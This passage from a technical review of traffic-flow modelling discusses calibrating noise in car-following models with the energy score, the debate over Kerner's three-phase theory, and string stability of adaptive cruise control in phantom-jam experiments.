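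Other calibrations compare the average of the simulated runs with the recording. Averaging cancels the simulated variance, so the penalty is 9 whatever the spread, and the result depends on chance and the limits of the search. This is only partly true when a parameter also changes the average. In the 2D-IDM, raising T₂ with T₁ fixed also raises the average time gap. Zhou and colleagues tested this effect by creating artificial recordings in which T ranged over 0.73 seconds, then fitting them with T₁ deliberately set 0.1 seconds too high. They predicted that the fit would shrink the range to 0.53 seconds to restore the average, and the median estimate was 0.546 seconds. The estimated range was therefore not a reliable measure of the spread, because the fit had used it to correct the average.

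The 2023 study recommended keeping only the simulated run closest to the recording. This preserves randomness, but the estimated spread then depends on the number of runs, because a widely scattered model has more chances to match the recording by luck as runs are added. For a single normally distributed quantity with a true standard deviation of 1, the method estimated 0.55 with 2 runs, 0.95 with 5, 1.275 with 20 and 1.325 with 100. In artificial car-following data with a true Q of 0.47, the median estimate rose from 0.13 with 20 runs to 0.24 with 2,000.

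The earlier study could not have shown this, because it used 200 runs throughout. It also compared the methods by their closest-run error on other recordings, which favours the method designed to minimise that error. In the 2026 paper, several of the same researchers withdraw the recommendation.

### The energy score

Their replacement is the energy score, which weather forecasters also use:

energy score = average distance from a simulated run to the recording − ½ × average distance between two simulated runs

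For a whole trajectory, the distance between two runs is the square root of the sum of squared differences in gap over all time steps. On its own, the first term would again favour a model without randomness. The second term grows as the simulated runs differ more from one another, so subtracting it rewards spread.

Extra spread in the model improves the score only as far as the recordings justify it. In the made-up case, increasing the model's standard deviation from 0 to 3 metres raises the first term by 0.99 and the amount subtracted by 1.69, so the score improves. Increasing it from 3 to 6 metres raises the first term by 1.97 but the amount subtracted by only another 1.69, so the score gets worse.

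A score is "strictly proper" if the true distribution has a better expected score over many recordings than any other distribution. Simulating more runs makes the energy score more precise without changing its expected value, provided the score's second term averages only over pairs of different runs.

It does not always give the best parameter estimates. When the true Q was 0.47, the median estimate was 0.38 from one artificial recording and 0.45 from twelve. But when Zhou and colleagues fitted all the main 2D-IDM parameters together, the mean-run method recovered the range of T more accurately, because the range also affects the average. Zhou and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood where a model's equations give the probability of each next state. This method chooses the parameters that make the recorded sequence most probable, and under ideal conditions it estimated Q at 0.468.

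### Eleven drivers behind an automated car

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on recordings of 11 human drivers, each following an automated car that accelerated, cruised, braked and stopped according to a preset speed profile. Each driver was meant to complete 12 runs, and 109 of the 132 planned runs produced data. Satellite positioning recorded the cars ten times a second, with spacing errors of at most 35 centimetres, so measurement error has only a small effect.

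The researchers left out one run at a time, calibrated the noise in the white-noise IDM on the others, and checked how much of the omitted run fell inside the band that should have contained 90% of it.

| Calibration method | Held-out data inside the 90% band | Simulated spread as a share of observed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the runs | 0.1% | 0% |
| Error of the mean run | 1.7% | 2% |
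| Error of the closest run | 34.4% | 56% |
| Energy score | 42.1% | 74% |

The energy score did best, but its band still missed more than half of the human driving. The band's narrowness explains only part of this failure. If the band had been centred correctly and the gaps were normally distributed, its spread, at 74% of the true value, would still have covered about 78% of the data. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the band being in the wrong place, because the IDM underneath the noise was systematically wrong about parts of the drive. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that a band wide enough to cover such errors would be too wide to be useful.

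A band of constant width would not fit these drivers either, because for all 11 the gap varied more from run to run at higher speeds. But this pattern disappeared within the middle third of the speed range, so it may partly reflect which part of the programme the drivers were on.

Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the variance that remained after removing their common response to the speed programme, and variation within drivers accounted for the other 24.7%. The standard deviation across the whole group was therefore about twice that of a typical driver from run to run. The split depends on who took part, and the experiment used one site, one pair of vehicles and one speed programme. Such a split would be hard to estimate from datasets such as highD, in which most drivers appear once, for a few seconds.

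### Variation that the driving context does not explain

The recordings also show how long deviations last. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between a driver's deviation from their usual following distance at one moment and their deviation five seconds later. It would be 1 if deviations never faded and 0 if they left no trace. The correlation was 0.569 for the human drivers, 0.219 for the white-noise IDM and only 0.152 for the 2D-IDM, although the 2D-IDM's changing time gap was meant to represent a lasting preference. A version with persistent noise came closest, at 0.641. The random part of its acceleration keeps 92% of its value from one tenth of a second to the next, so it halves in about 0.8 seconds.

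The paper's main text describes these deviations as accelerations, but a caption defines them as departures from the driver's average spacing. The caption must be right, because white noise in acceleration would have a correlation of practically zero after five seconds. Deviations in spacing stay correlated for longer because a brief push on the pedal changes the speed, which gradually changes the gap, and the driver needs time to correct it.

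Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, studied the same problem in motorway traffic from highD. By context they mean the gap, the speed and the speed difference, the inputs of an ordinary acceleration law. Their model divides each recorded acceleration into three parts:

acceleration = average response to the context + deviation that persists over time + independent noise

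The independent noise accounts for measurement error in the recorded accelerations. The persistent deviation represents influences that the three inputs leave out, such as the driver's attention and intentions, misjudged distances, brake lights or the weather.

They tested the model on 30 pairs of cars, running 200 ten-second simulations from each starting point. When a neural network supplied the average response, replacing white noise with persistent deviations reduced the typical gap error from 4.50 to 1.38 metres. When the IDM, an older formula, supplied the average response, the same change reduced the error from 3.09 to 2.42 metres. On this measure, the IDM with persistent deviations was more accurate than the neural network with white noise.

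Zhang and colleagues emphasise varying the duration of the deviations with the traffic situation, but compared with a fixed duration, this reduced the gap error only from 1.384 metres to 1.380. Nearly all of the improvement comes from letting deviations persist at all. Part of the benefit also comes from starting each simulation with the driver's recent deviations. This is possible when forecasting the behaviour of a driver under observation, but not in a general standard for drivers nobody has recorded.

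The typical duration they found implies a correlation in acceleration of about 0.42 after one second, close to the 0.43 of the persistent noise in the 2026 study. The match is partly luck, because Zhou and colleagues chose their value for comparison and did not fit it. Still, both studies suggest that disturbances last about a second in the acceleration and considerably longer in the gap.

Neither study shows that the deviations are random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a variable missing from the data may cause a persistent pattern. If drivers are responding to the car two ahead, for instance, their sensible response will appear as noise in a model that includes only the nearest car. The measured spread therefore depends on the acceleration law and its inputs as well as on the drivers.

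### Using a band to test a controller

If an assessor flagged a controller whenever its gap fell outside the best band from the 2026 study, the same rule would flag the study's human drivers 57.9% of the time. A flag would therefore be almost useless as evidence that a machine drives abnormally. Staying inside the band would be no better as evidence of normal driving, because the controller would be following the IDM's errors more closely than people do.

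Even an accurate 90% band applies to each moment separately. If a run contains the equivalent of ten independent moments, a normal driver has a 65% chance of leaving the band at least once. A pass mark should therefore be based on the share of time spent outside the band, or on a wider band designed to contain whole runs.

A band for the whole group has to be about twice as wide as one for a single driver, if the variance divides between and within drivers as it did among the 11. A controller could switch every few seconds between a cautious driver's gap and an aggressive driver's gap and stay within the group band without being flagged, although no one in the group drives like that. A better test would compare the controller's average gap with the differences between drivers. It would also compare the size and duration of the controller's fluctuations around that average with the variation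 within one driver.

A controller could match the human average and still drive unlike most of the people around it. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) gives each vehicle a score based on jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. In two sets of American motorway recordings, automated and human-driven vehicles both averaged about 1.2 once the score included sideways movement, but scores varied more within each group than between the two.

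An assessor can avoid the IDM's errors by taking the band directly from recorded driving, as Zhou, Jin and colleagues do with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap at each speed. Such a band contains 90% of the data used to build it by construction, so the 42.1% result is not evidence against it. But its width combines differences between drivers, variation within each driver's behaviour and measurement error. An assessor using a band based on speed alone would also treat a 15-metre gap the same whether the leader is pulling away or braking hard.

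## Synchronised flow and the dispute over it

The Hefei recording is consistent with two accounts of how drivers behave. In the first, which the 2D-IDM uses, a driver's preferred gap changes from time to time. In the second, the driver ignores the gap as long as it stays within limits. A controller that never corrects its gap is therefore abnormal under the first account but normal under the second. Boris Kerner, a traffic researcher then at Daimler, built a theory of congestion on the second account. Critics reply that ordinary car-following models explain the same traffic.

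### Three phases of traffic

Kerner (2010), in *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*, divides traffic into three phases:

- Free flow is uncongested traffic.
- A wide moving jam is a stretch of dense, very slow traffic that travels upstream. Its downstream front, where cars accelerate out of it, keeps the same average speed even when the jam passes through a bottleneck or other congestion.
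- Synchronised flow is all other congested traffic. Its downstream front often stays at a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp.

Speeds in neighbouring lanes tend to converge in synchronised flow. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) reports the same convergence in all types of congested traffic, so convergence does not distinguish synchronised flow from other congested traffic.

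The theory is based partly on detector measurements from congested roads, where flow varies widely at the same density. Most models nevertheless assume that steady traffic has one flow for each density, a relationship called the fundamental diagram. *Three-Phase Traffic Theory and Highway Capacity* objects that a curve drawn through detector data cannot show this, because it averages over uneven, changing traffic. For the same reason, the scatter in the data does not show that steady traffic can have more than one flow at a given density.

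The other observation is that the same flow sometimes causes breakdown, the change from free to congested traffic at a bottleneck, and sometimes does not. In detector recordings, Kerner also found patches of congestion that formed at one bottleneck, travelled upstream to another and set off congestion that stayed there. Traffic at the second bottleneck had been free until the patch arrived, so the road could sustain either free or congested traffic at that flow.

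### Many gaps at one speed

Kerner's main hypothesis is that drivers in synchronised flow accept every gap in a range:

safe gap ≤ gap ≤ G

G is the synchronisation gap, the distance within which a driver starts matching the speed of a slower leader. Both limits depend on speed, so the accepted states fill a two-dimensional region on a plot of gap against speed.

At 20 metres per second, the IDM follower from the earlier example has only one equilibrium gap, 34.3 metres. If the gap is 25 metres and the leader stays at the same speed, the follower brakes at about 0.77 metres per second squared. Kerner's driver, with gap limits of, say, 20 and 40 metres, would keep the same speed.

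Even if drivers do ignore the gap within limits, it does not follow that this habit explains why traffic breaks down.

### Why breakdown needs a large enough disturbance

Suppose a car merges from an on-ramp and the drivers behind it slow to its speed, which Kerner calls speed adaptation. Some of them then accelerate away from the slower car, usually by moving to a faster lane, which he calls over-acceleration. Drivers who change lanes must first wait for a gap. This wait has little to do with reaction time, so an automated vehicle that reacted instantly would also have to wait.

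The wait to escape is short in free flow and longer in denser synchronised flow, and Kerner assumes that the chance of escaping drops abruptly between the two. Over-acceleration dissolves a small slowdown, but after a large one, cars bunch up, fewer escape and the low speed sustains itself. A disturbance therefore has to exceed a critical size to cause breakdown. *Microscopic features of the effect of vehicle overacceleration on traffic flow* (2025) repeats this explanation and maintains that no standard traffic model can account for this kind of breakdown.

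On this account, a bottleneck has a range of capacities. At flows below the minimum, congestion dissolves even if a large disturbance caused it. Between the minimum and the maximum, traffic flows freely until a large enough disturbance makes it break down. Above the maximum, traffic breaks down without an outside trigger, though sometimes only after a delay.

At each flow rate, traffic therefore has some probability of breaking down. Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, estimates this probability by simulating 30 minutes of traffic 40 times with different random numbers. If traffic breaks down in ten of the runs, the estimated probability is 0.25.

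### A controller that leaves its gap alone

Kerner's proposal for automated vehicles is to copy the human habit. Inside the region, the vehicle follows this rule:

acceleration = K × speed difference

The second term of the classical ACC formula from the first section pulls the gap towards a target. Kerner's controller corrects its gap only when the gap exceeds G, and a separate safety rule applies below the safe gap.

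In the main simulations K is 0.6 per second, and the region runs from a time gap of about 1 second to 1.4 seconds. The ACC vehicle has a target time gap of 1.3 seconds, with k₁ at 0.3 and k₂ at 0.6. Suppose each vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second when a car merges ahead of it at the same speed, leaving a gap of 26 metres. At that speed the ACC vehicle's target gap is 32.5 metres, so it brakes at 0.3 × 6.5, or about 2 metres per second squared. Kerner's vehicle does not brake, because 26 metres is a time gap of 1.04 seconds, which is within the region.

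The gap still changes with the leader's speed. Since the acceleration is K times the rate at which the gap changes, any change in the vehicle's speed equals K times the change in gap. With K at 0.6 per second, if the leader slows from 25 to 20 metres per second, the follower's gap shrinks by 5 / 0.6, or 8.3 metres. A gap that started at 32.5 metres would settle at 24.2 metres and return to 32.5 when the leader regained its speed.

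Kerner compared this controller with classical ACC in *Physics of Autonomous Driving based on Three-Phase Traffic Theory* (2017). The 2020 study makes the comparison in more detail, on a single-lane road with an on-ramp. The automated vehicles are distributed randomly among simulated human drivers, and the ACC settings satisfy the condition for string stability.

| Traffic | Flow at which breakdown starts to occur (vehicles/h) | Flow at which every run breaks down (vehicles/h) |
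|---|---|---|
| All human | 2,290 | 2,360 |
| 2% classical ACC | 2,265 | 2,330 |
| 2% Kerner's controller | 2,290 | 2,360 |
| 20% classical ACC | 2,050 | 2,147 |
| 20% Kerner's controller | 2,308 | 2,371 |

With 20% classical ACC, both limits fall by about a tenth. Kerner's controller raises them by less than 1%, so its advantage over ACC comes almost entirely from avoiding that drop, and the claim that it improves on human traffic rests on a very small difference.

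Merging caused the disruption. In one run, a human driver merged in front of an ACC vehicle, and the gap term alone produced braking of 5.2 metres per second squared, which the model capped at 3. Kerner's vehicle was also below the safe gap in this situation, but it braked gently because its safety rule depends more on the speed difference than on the gap, and the merging car was not slower. So part of the benefit came from the safety rule rather than from ignoring the gap inside the region. Kerner also blended the two controllers in different proportions, and the average slowdown grew almost linearly with the share of the classical formula.

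Raising the ACC target time gap from 1.3 to 1.5 and then 2 seconds increased the probability of traffic breakdown, because the vehicle had more distance to recover after each merge. An assessor who looked only at the gaps might have rated the 2-second setting the most cautious.

Mixing vehicle types also contributed to the problem. At a flow of 2,150 vehicles an hour, traffic broke down in every run in which 20% of vehicles used classical ACC, but not when all of them did. Kerner acknowledges that other ACC parameters might give different results and that cooperation between merging vehicles could reduce the problem.

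An earlier version of the controller looked much more beneficial. In the 2010 simulations of a two-lane road, breakdown disappeared once about 28% of vehicles used it. But those vehicles also reacted without the long delays of the simulated human drivers, which Kerner says partly explains the improvement. The comparison does not separate the effect of faster reactions from that of the gap rule.

### The same transitions without human drivers

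In *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic*, Kerner (2023) simulated a two-lane road with an on-ramp, where every vehicle used classical ACC with a single target gap for each speed. All three phases appeared, including synchronised flow, although one might expect that phase to vanish without human drivers if their choice of gap caused it.

In the main example, 2,571 vehicles an hour arrived in each lane and 720 more came from the ramp. Traffic flowed freely until Kerner added 180 vehicles an hour to the ramp flow for two minutes, which caused congestion that persisted after the surge ended. A temporary surge could have this effect at total flows between 5,792 and 5,868 vehicles an hour. Above that range, traffic broke down without a surge, after 51 minutes at a ramp flow of 729 vehicles an hour and after 5 minutes at 780.

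Kerner traced the persistence of the congestion to lane changing. Vehicles moved from the right lane, beside the ramp, to the left lane 6.1 times a minute in free flow and 2.8 times a minute in synchronised flow. As the average time gap fell from about 1.18 seconds to nearly 1 second, fewer spaces met the safety conditions for changing lanes. With a single lane, the range of flows in which a surge could cause lasting congestion shrank from 76 vehicles an hour to 5.

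Kerner added a condition to the lane-changing rule that stopped a slow vehicle from pulling out in front of a much faster one. Congestion then stayed in the right lane, but a surge could set it off over a wider range of ramp flows, starting at 360 vehicles an hour instead of 650.

These results support Kerner's account of over-acceleration, but they also suggest that the two-dimensional region is less essential, because vehicles with one target gap for each speed still produced synchronised flow.

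### The critics' case

Schönhof and Helbing, who examined about 400 congestion patterns on a German autobahn, argued that Kerner's phases lack precise definitions. *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022) summarises their objection that the classification is qualitative and not general. In practice, a moving patch of synchronised flow looks like a wide moving jam, and an observer may have to wait until it reaches the next bottleneck to tell which it is.

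Treiber, Kesting and Helbing tried to reproduce the disputed patterns with models that have a single equilibrium curve. They simulated the IDM on a one-lane road with an on-ramp. The desired speed was 120 km/h, the time gap T was 1 second, the standstill gap was 2 metres, the maximum acceleration was 1.2 m/s² and the comfortable deceleration was 1.3 m/s². Light bottlenecks produced a spreading region of even, moving congestion, a pattern that Kerner had described as synchronised flow. At moderate bottlenecks, traffic stayed fairly steady near the ramp and developed stop-and-go waves further upstream.

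To explain the second pattern, they favour an instability in which disturbances grow only as they travel away from the ramp, so traffic beside the ramp stays steady while jams form a few kilometres behind it. They attribute the scatter in detector data partly to differences between drivers and vehicles, which most simple models leave out.

Some congested patterns in the IDM simulations appeared only after an outside disturbance, at flows where traffic could otherwise have stayed free. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no standard model can produce breakdown that needs a trigger.

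Treiber and colleagues then simulated the Kerner-Klenov model, which represents the human drivers in all of Kerner's mixed-traffic comparisons above. One of its parameters sets the width of the two-dimensional region. When they reduced the region to a single curve, they found essentially the same patterns. This is good evidence that the patterns do not depend on the region, but it does not count against over-acceleration, because the model kept its other rules, including its random delays.

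With its other parameters fixed, the IDM produces the spreading pattern only if maximum acceleration is between 0.93 and 1.3 metres per second squared. Above that range, it produces no stop-and-go waves at all. The Stuttgart calibrations gave values from 0.98 to 1.56 for three drivers, although their other parameters also differed. Ordinary uncertainty in a fitted human car-following model could therefore change the kind of congestion a simulation produces.

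*Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (Ramana and Jabari, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which each driver has a different speed-gap curve and reaction time. On a ring road, cars bunched behind the slowest vehicle. The cars directly behind it drove in what resembled synchronised flow, and stop-and-go waves formed further back. *Microscopic driving theory with non-hypothetical congested steady state* (2013) also lists several single-curve models that can reproduce findings of three-phase theory, and notes that Kerner's supporters have criticised some of them.

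### Kerner's reply

In a 2010 paper, Kerner responded to Schönhof and Helbing on both data and models. They had reported disturbances that grew into jams on a stretch of road without ramps. Kerner and Klenov reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that synchronised flow had first formed at an off-ramp and only later turned into a wide moving jam.

Kerner objects that many single-curve models produce dense congestion without waves behind a severe bottleneck. According to Kerner, the front of a real wide moving jam keeps its speed whatever traffic lies ahead. In these models the front slows down when dense, wave-free congestion lies ahead, so he concludes that such congestion does not represent real traffic. This is a serious objection to some versions of the IDM, but it does not apply to the one that Treiber and colleagues used in 2010. They show that the IDM produces dense, wave-free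 congestion only if the standstill gap is less than a × T². With their parameters, that threshold is 1.2 metres and the standstill gap is 2 metres.

Kerner also warns that researchers can make simulated patterns resemble real ones by choosing suitable starting and boundary conditions, which is true for both sides. The Kerner-Klenov model has 11 parameters besides vehicle length, plus two functions with five more constants, while the IDM has five parameters. Treiber and colleagues proposed calibrating the rival models, testing them on new data and taking the number of parameters into account. They conceded that several mechanisms could explain many of the observations. Twelve years later, *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* still described the debate as inconclusive.

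### What the dispute changes in a test

An assessor can judge gaps against a range without settling the dispute, because both sides accept that gaps vary widely at a given speed. The dispute matters when the assessor asks whether the controller should return to a preferred gap. To test whether human drivers do this, researchers could have them follow a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed from several starting gaps and measure whether their acceleration depends on the gap.

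A more serious mistake would be to approve a controller that causes breakdown. Kerner's ACC vehicles would pass a test in which a line of them follows a leader along one lane and must damp small disturbances, but problems appeared when human drivers merged in front of them. A test therefore needs an on-ramp and mixed traffic, and the 2023 results suggest that it also needs a second lane.

The result also depends on the flow tested. At 2,250 vehicles an hour, neither the all-human traffic nor the traffic with 2% ACC would have broken down, so the controller would have looked harmless. At 2,280, only the traffic with ACC could break down. Even at that flow, one run without a breakdown is weak evidence that the controller is harmless. If the probability of breakdown is 0.25, an assessor needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

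Choosing the simulated human drivers is harder. Kerner dismisses nearly all earlier simulations of mixed traffic as invalid because their human drivers follow standard models. But Kerner's own comparisons use only the Kerner-Klenov model, so they cannot show that ACC also does harm under other models. An assessor could repeat the on-ramp test with IDM drivers, using parameters that allow triggered breakdown. If ACC lowered capacity with both kinds of simulated driver, the finding would no longer depend on who is right about synchronised flow.

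## Phantom jams and string stability

The breakdowns in Kerner's simulations began where cars merged from an on-ramp. Traffic made up entirely of human drivers can also jam on a road with no ramps, lane changes or obstacles. This is a problem for the third premise, which takes human traffic as a good enough collective standard.

### The ring-road experiment

Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) had 22 cars drive round a single-lane circular track 230 metres in circumference, or one car for every 10.5 metres. The drivers were told to hold 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), a news release on the study. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam formed about ten minutes later. Some cars stopped briefly. The jam moved backwards round the track at about 20 km/h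 as cars joined its tail and left its front.

This is a pure phantom jam, because the drivers produced it only by following one another. MIT's *Traffic Modeling* website describes how a small disturbance in a line of evenly spaced cars grows into a wave of dense traffic.

The same research group then varied the number of cars. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes 19 sessions on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium, where 52 students took turns driving 10 to 40 identical cars. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jammed with 32 or more, while sessions with 28 to 30 cars showed both kinds of flow. The threshold therefore lay between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, below the density of 96 on the 2008 track.

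On the first day, the speed swings did not increase with density, even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues attribute this to extreme caution, since the drivers did not seem to be trying to reach the target speed, and they kept only that day's warm-up sessions in the main analysis. Excluding the other sessions is reasonable for locating a threshold, but they matter for a baseline because they suggest that people can avoid phantom jams at high density by driving slowly and carefully, so human traffic does not provide a single standard of collective behavior.

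### One follower and a line of followers

A follower is locally stable if its speed settles after the leader's speed changes. String stability also requires the disturbance to shrink from each car to the next.

Ramana and Jabari illustrate the difference between local and string stability with seven simulated cars. Car 1 slows slightly. Car 2 reacts late, when its gap is already too small, so it has to slow to below car 1's speed. When car 1 speeds up again, car 2 is late again and ends up going faster than car 1. These swings in speed grow from car to car until car 7 has to stop. Each car's own oscillations still tend to die away over time, so every follower is locally stable even though the line is string unstable.

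Whether a disturbance grows can also depend on its size. In a linearly unstable line, any disturbance grows, however small. A metastable line absorbs small disturbances but not large ones. The traffic in the previous section behaved this way, breaking down only after a surge from the ramp. The sessions with both free and jammed flow suggest that traffic on the circle was also metastable at those densities. The usual formula for string stability covers only small disturbances.

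### The condition for string stability

The derivation uses the cruise-control law from the first section, with s₀ for the standstill gap and T for the target time gap:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − v × T) + k₂ × speed difference

In steady traffic, both terms are zero. Let x₀ be the leader's displacement from where it would have been in steady traffic, and x the follower's. The gap then differs from its steady value by x₀ − x. With a dot for each rate of change over time, the law becomes:

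ẍ = k₁ × (x₀ − x − Tẋ) + k₂ × (ẋ₀ − ẋ)

Suppose the leader's speed swings gently up and down at angular frequency ω, so that one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. A locally stable follower settles into a swing of the same frequency but a different size. In complex notation each dot becomes a multiplication by iω, which gives the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's:

x / x₀ = (k₁ + ik₂ω) / (k₁ − ω² + i(k₂ + k₁T)ω)

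Shang and Wang derive a more general version of this ratio. Its magnitude is the gain:

gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²]

The disturbance does not grow if the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Multiplying out, cancelling the common terms and dividing by ω² leaves:

ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁ ≥ 0

The ω² term makes this easy to satisfy for fast swings, but it is negligible for very slow ones. For the inequality to hold at all frequencies, the other three terms must add up to zero or more without it. Dividing them by 2k₁ gives the condition:

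k₁T²/2 + k₂T ≥ 1

Kerner credits this result to Liang and Peng. The left side, called the stability sum below, does not contain the standstill gap, so a line of cars can be string stable whether they stop five metres or half a metre apart.

For k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives 0.11 + 0.75 = 0.86, so the line is unstable. A time gap of 2 seconds gives 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the line is stable. The threshold for stability is a time gap of about 1.7 seconds.

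An assessor who watched one follower respond to a few quick speed changes would miss the instability at 1.5 seconds. Only speed oscillations with periods longer than about 38 seconds grow. The fastest-growing one, with a period of 57 seconds, grows by 0.7% per car and takes 96 cars to double.

Kerner's ACC vehicles from the previous section have a stability sum of 1.03, which is barely stable. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) applies the same law to production cars. The settings that Shang and Wang use, which were calibrated to field recordings, give a sum of only 0.30. In their simulated line of ten vehicles, the leader's speed varied between 21 and 24.5 metres per second, and the last car's speed varied between about 17 and 28.

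### Are the fitted human laws stable?

A similar condition applies to other acceleration laws. Near a steady state, a law depends on three sensitivities: A, the acceleration gained per metre of gap; B, the acceleration lost per unit of the follower's own speed; and C, the acceleration gained per unit of the leader's speed. According to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), the line is string stable if B² − C² ≥ 2A. For the cruise-control law, this is the same as the condition above, so (B² − C²) / 2A generalises the stability sum.

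For the three IDM fits from Stuttgart at 36 km/h, the stability sum is 0.63, 0.95 and 2.1. A line of copies of either of the first two drivers would amplify small disturbances, while copies of the third would damp them strongly. But replacing the third driver's comfortable deceleration with the first driver's reduces the sum to 1.1. A controller "as stable as a human" could therefore be on either side of the stability threshold, depending on which driver the researchers recorded and on a parameter that their recordings hardly determine.

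### What reaction delay does

The derivation assumes that the follower responds instantly. If the follower instead applies each acceleration one second late, still with k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a time gap of 2 seconds, very slow swings still shrink, because one second is a small part of them. But swings that last about 7 seconds now grow by 15% per car, although the stability sum is still 1.2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, swings of every length shrink.

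With a delay, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. This is a problem for the sixth premise, because the same formula with the same settings can be string stable for a machine that reacts quickly and unstable for a human who reacts more slowly. Anticipation probably offsets part of the delay's effect in real drivers.

### Waves that need noise

The rival account starts from experimental details that linear instability does not explain well. In *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic*, Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues (2025) report that waves on the ring appeared after irregular waits of one to several minutes and did not build up gradually from an initial disturbance. They also cite experiments with lines of cars behind a leader at constant speed, in which the speed swings grew quickly over the first few cars and more slowly further back. Repeated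 amplification by a fixed percentage would produce the opposite pattern.

In their model, a driver's average response is:

acceleration = [λ × (gap − T × v) + speed difference] / current time gap

Here λ sets how strongly the driver corrects the gap. In steady traffic the current time gap equals T, so k₁ is λ/T and k₂ is 1/T. The stability sum is then 1 + λT/2, which exceeds 1 for any settings, so without noise this line of cars always returns to even flow.

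Dufour and colleagues simulated 22 such cars on a ring and added white noise to their accelerations. Below a certain noise level, traffic stayed fairly even. Above it, stop-and-go waves appeared after long and variable waits. Once formed, the waves persisted at somewhat lower noise levels but died out before the noise reached zero. The noise therefore sustained the waves as well as starting them. It can do this because the model divides the response by the current time gap, so drivers react strongly when close and weakly when far away. This unevenness has more effect when fluctuations are large, and a formula for small disturbances leaves it out.

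The threshold in this study corresponds to a noise intensity Q of about 0.3 m²/s³, close to values that other researchers have fitted to human driving. A companion study, *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, is less convincing about whether the amount of noise is realistic. It adds noise to the driver's perception of the gap, and waves appear when the error exceeds about 2.6 metres. However, the simulation draws a new error every hundredth of a second, so most of the error averages out. When the errors persisted for around 5 seconds, which is more like human misjudgement, the threshold corresponded to a typical error of about 10 metres, larger than the average gap of 7.5 metres on the simulated ring.

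Treiber and Kesting reach the more mixed conclusion that noise alone can produce realistic waves in slow traffic such as bicycles, while cars also need a line that is at best marginally stable. They simulated a Chinese experiment in which a line of cars followed a leader at 30 km/h, and tried each possible cause separately. With instability alone, the waves grew in the wrong pattern along the line, and even the best fit needed an implausibly low maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s². White noise with Q at 0.32 m²/s³ nearly matched the data, but only when the line was close to the stability threshold. Dufour and colleagues' model contradicts this conclusion for one particular formula. They acknowledge that observing traffic as a whole is not enough to distinguish the mechanisms, and plan virtual-reality experiments that vary them separately.

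A deterministic test can miss waves. If an assessor disturbs the leader once and simulates the followers without noise, Dufour and colleagues' line of vehicles will pass every time. To detect the waves, the assessor would have to add noise, run the simulation long enough for a wave to appear, and repeat it. In the companion study, each simulation ran for 1,000 seconds before measurement began, with 100 repetitions at each noise level.

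A stability sum of 1 may also be too low a threshold. In the companion study, waves formed even though the sum was 1.09. Strengthening the whole response by 20% raised the sum to 1.31 and removed the waves at the same noise level.

### Is starting a jam a safety failure?

String stability is a poor guide to whether a vehicle will crash. In the earlier stable example, both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second, and a time gap of 2 seconds plus a standstill gap of 2 metres puts the follower 52 metres behind its leader. The leader brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, which takes 39 metres. If the follower can brake as hard as its formula requires, up to 6.3 metres per second squared, it stops safely. If its system limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the cap in Kerner's ACC simulations, it needs at least 104 metres to stop and has only 91. The limit doesn't affect its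 response to small disturbances, so the car would pass the string-stability test and still hit its leader. Conversely, an IDM driver can amplify disturbances without ever colliding with anything.

Amplification endangers drivers further back, who have to brake harder than the drivers in front of them did. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that waves travel upstream at 10 to 20 km/h, some of them for as far as 50 kilometres. At those speeds, a wave takes two and a half to five hours to travel 50 kilometres. If it contributes to a collision near the end, the car that started it will have left the road long before, and the collision will not appear in that car's crash record.

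There is limited evidence that waves cause crashes. Zheng, Ahn and Monsere (2010), in *Impact of Traffic Oscillations on Freeway Crash Occurrences*, compared traffic before 82 freeway crashes with traffic at the same times on days without a crash, matching for congestion, road geometry and weather. Each one-unit increase in the standard deviation of speed raised the odds of a crash, mainly rear-end, by about 8%, averaged over 20 randomly drawn sets of comparison days. These increases compound, so a nine-unit increase would roughly double the odds. In congestion, variation in speed mattered more than average traffic conditions.

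In *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes*, Kockelman and Ma (2010) used 30-second records from several Southern California freeways and found no evidence that speed or its variation triggers crashes. They estimated speeds from single detector loops, which do not measure speed directly, so estimation error could have hidden a modest effect. The matched design of Zheng and colleagues is better suited to isolating the effect of speed variation, but it cannot show that the oscillations caused the crashes, and neither study traced a wave to the vehicle that started it.

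On this evidence, a controller that starts jams probably adds some risk for other people, though how much is uncertain. An assessor should report that risk separately from the controller's own collision risk, because averaging the two would let a large gap ahead of the vehicle offset harm behind it.

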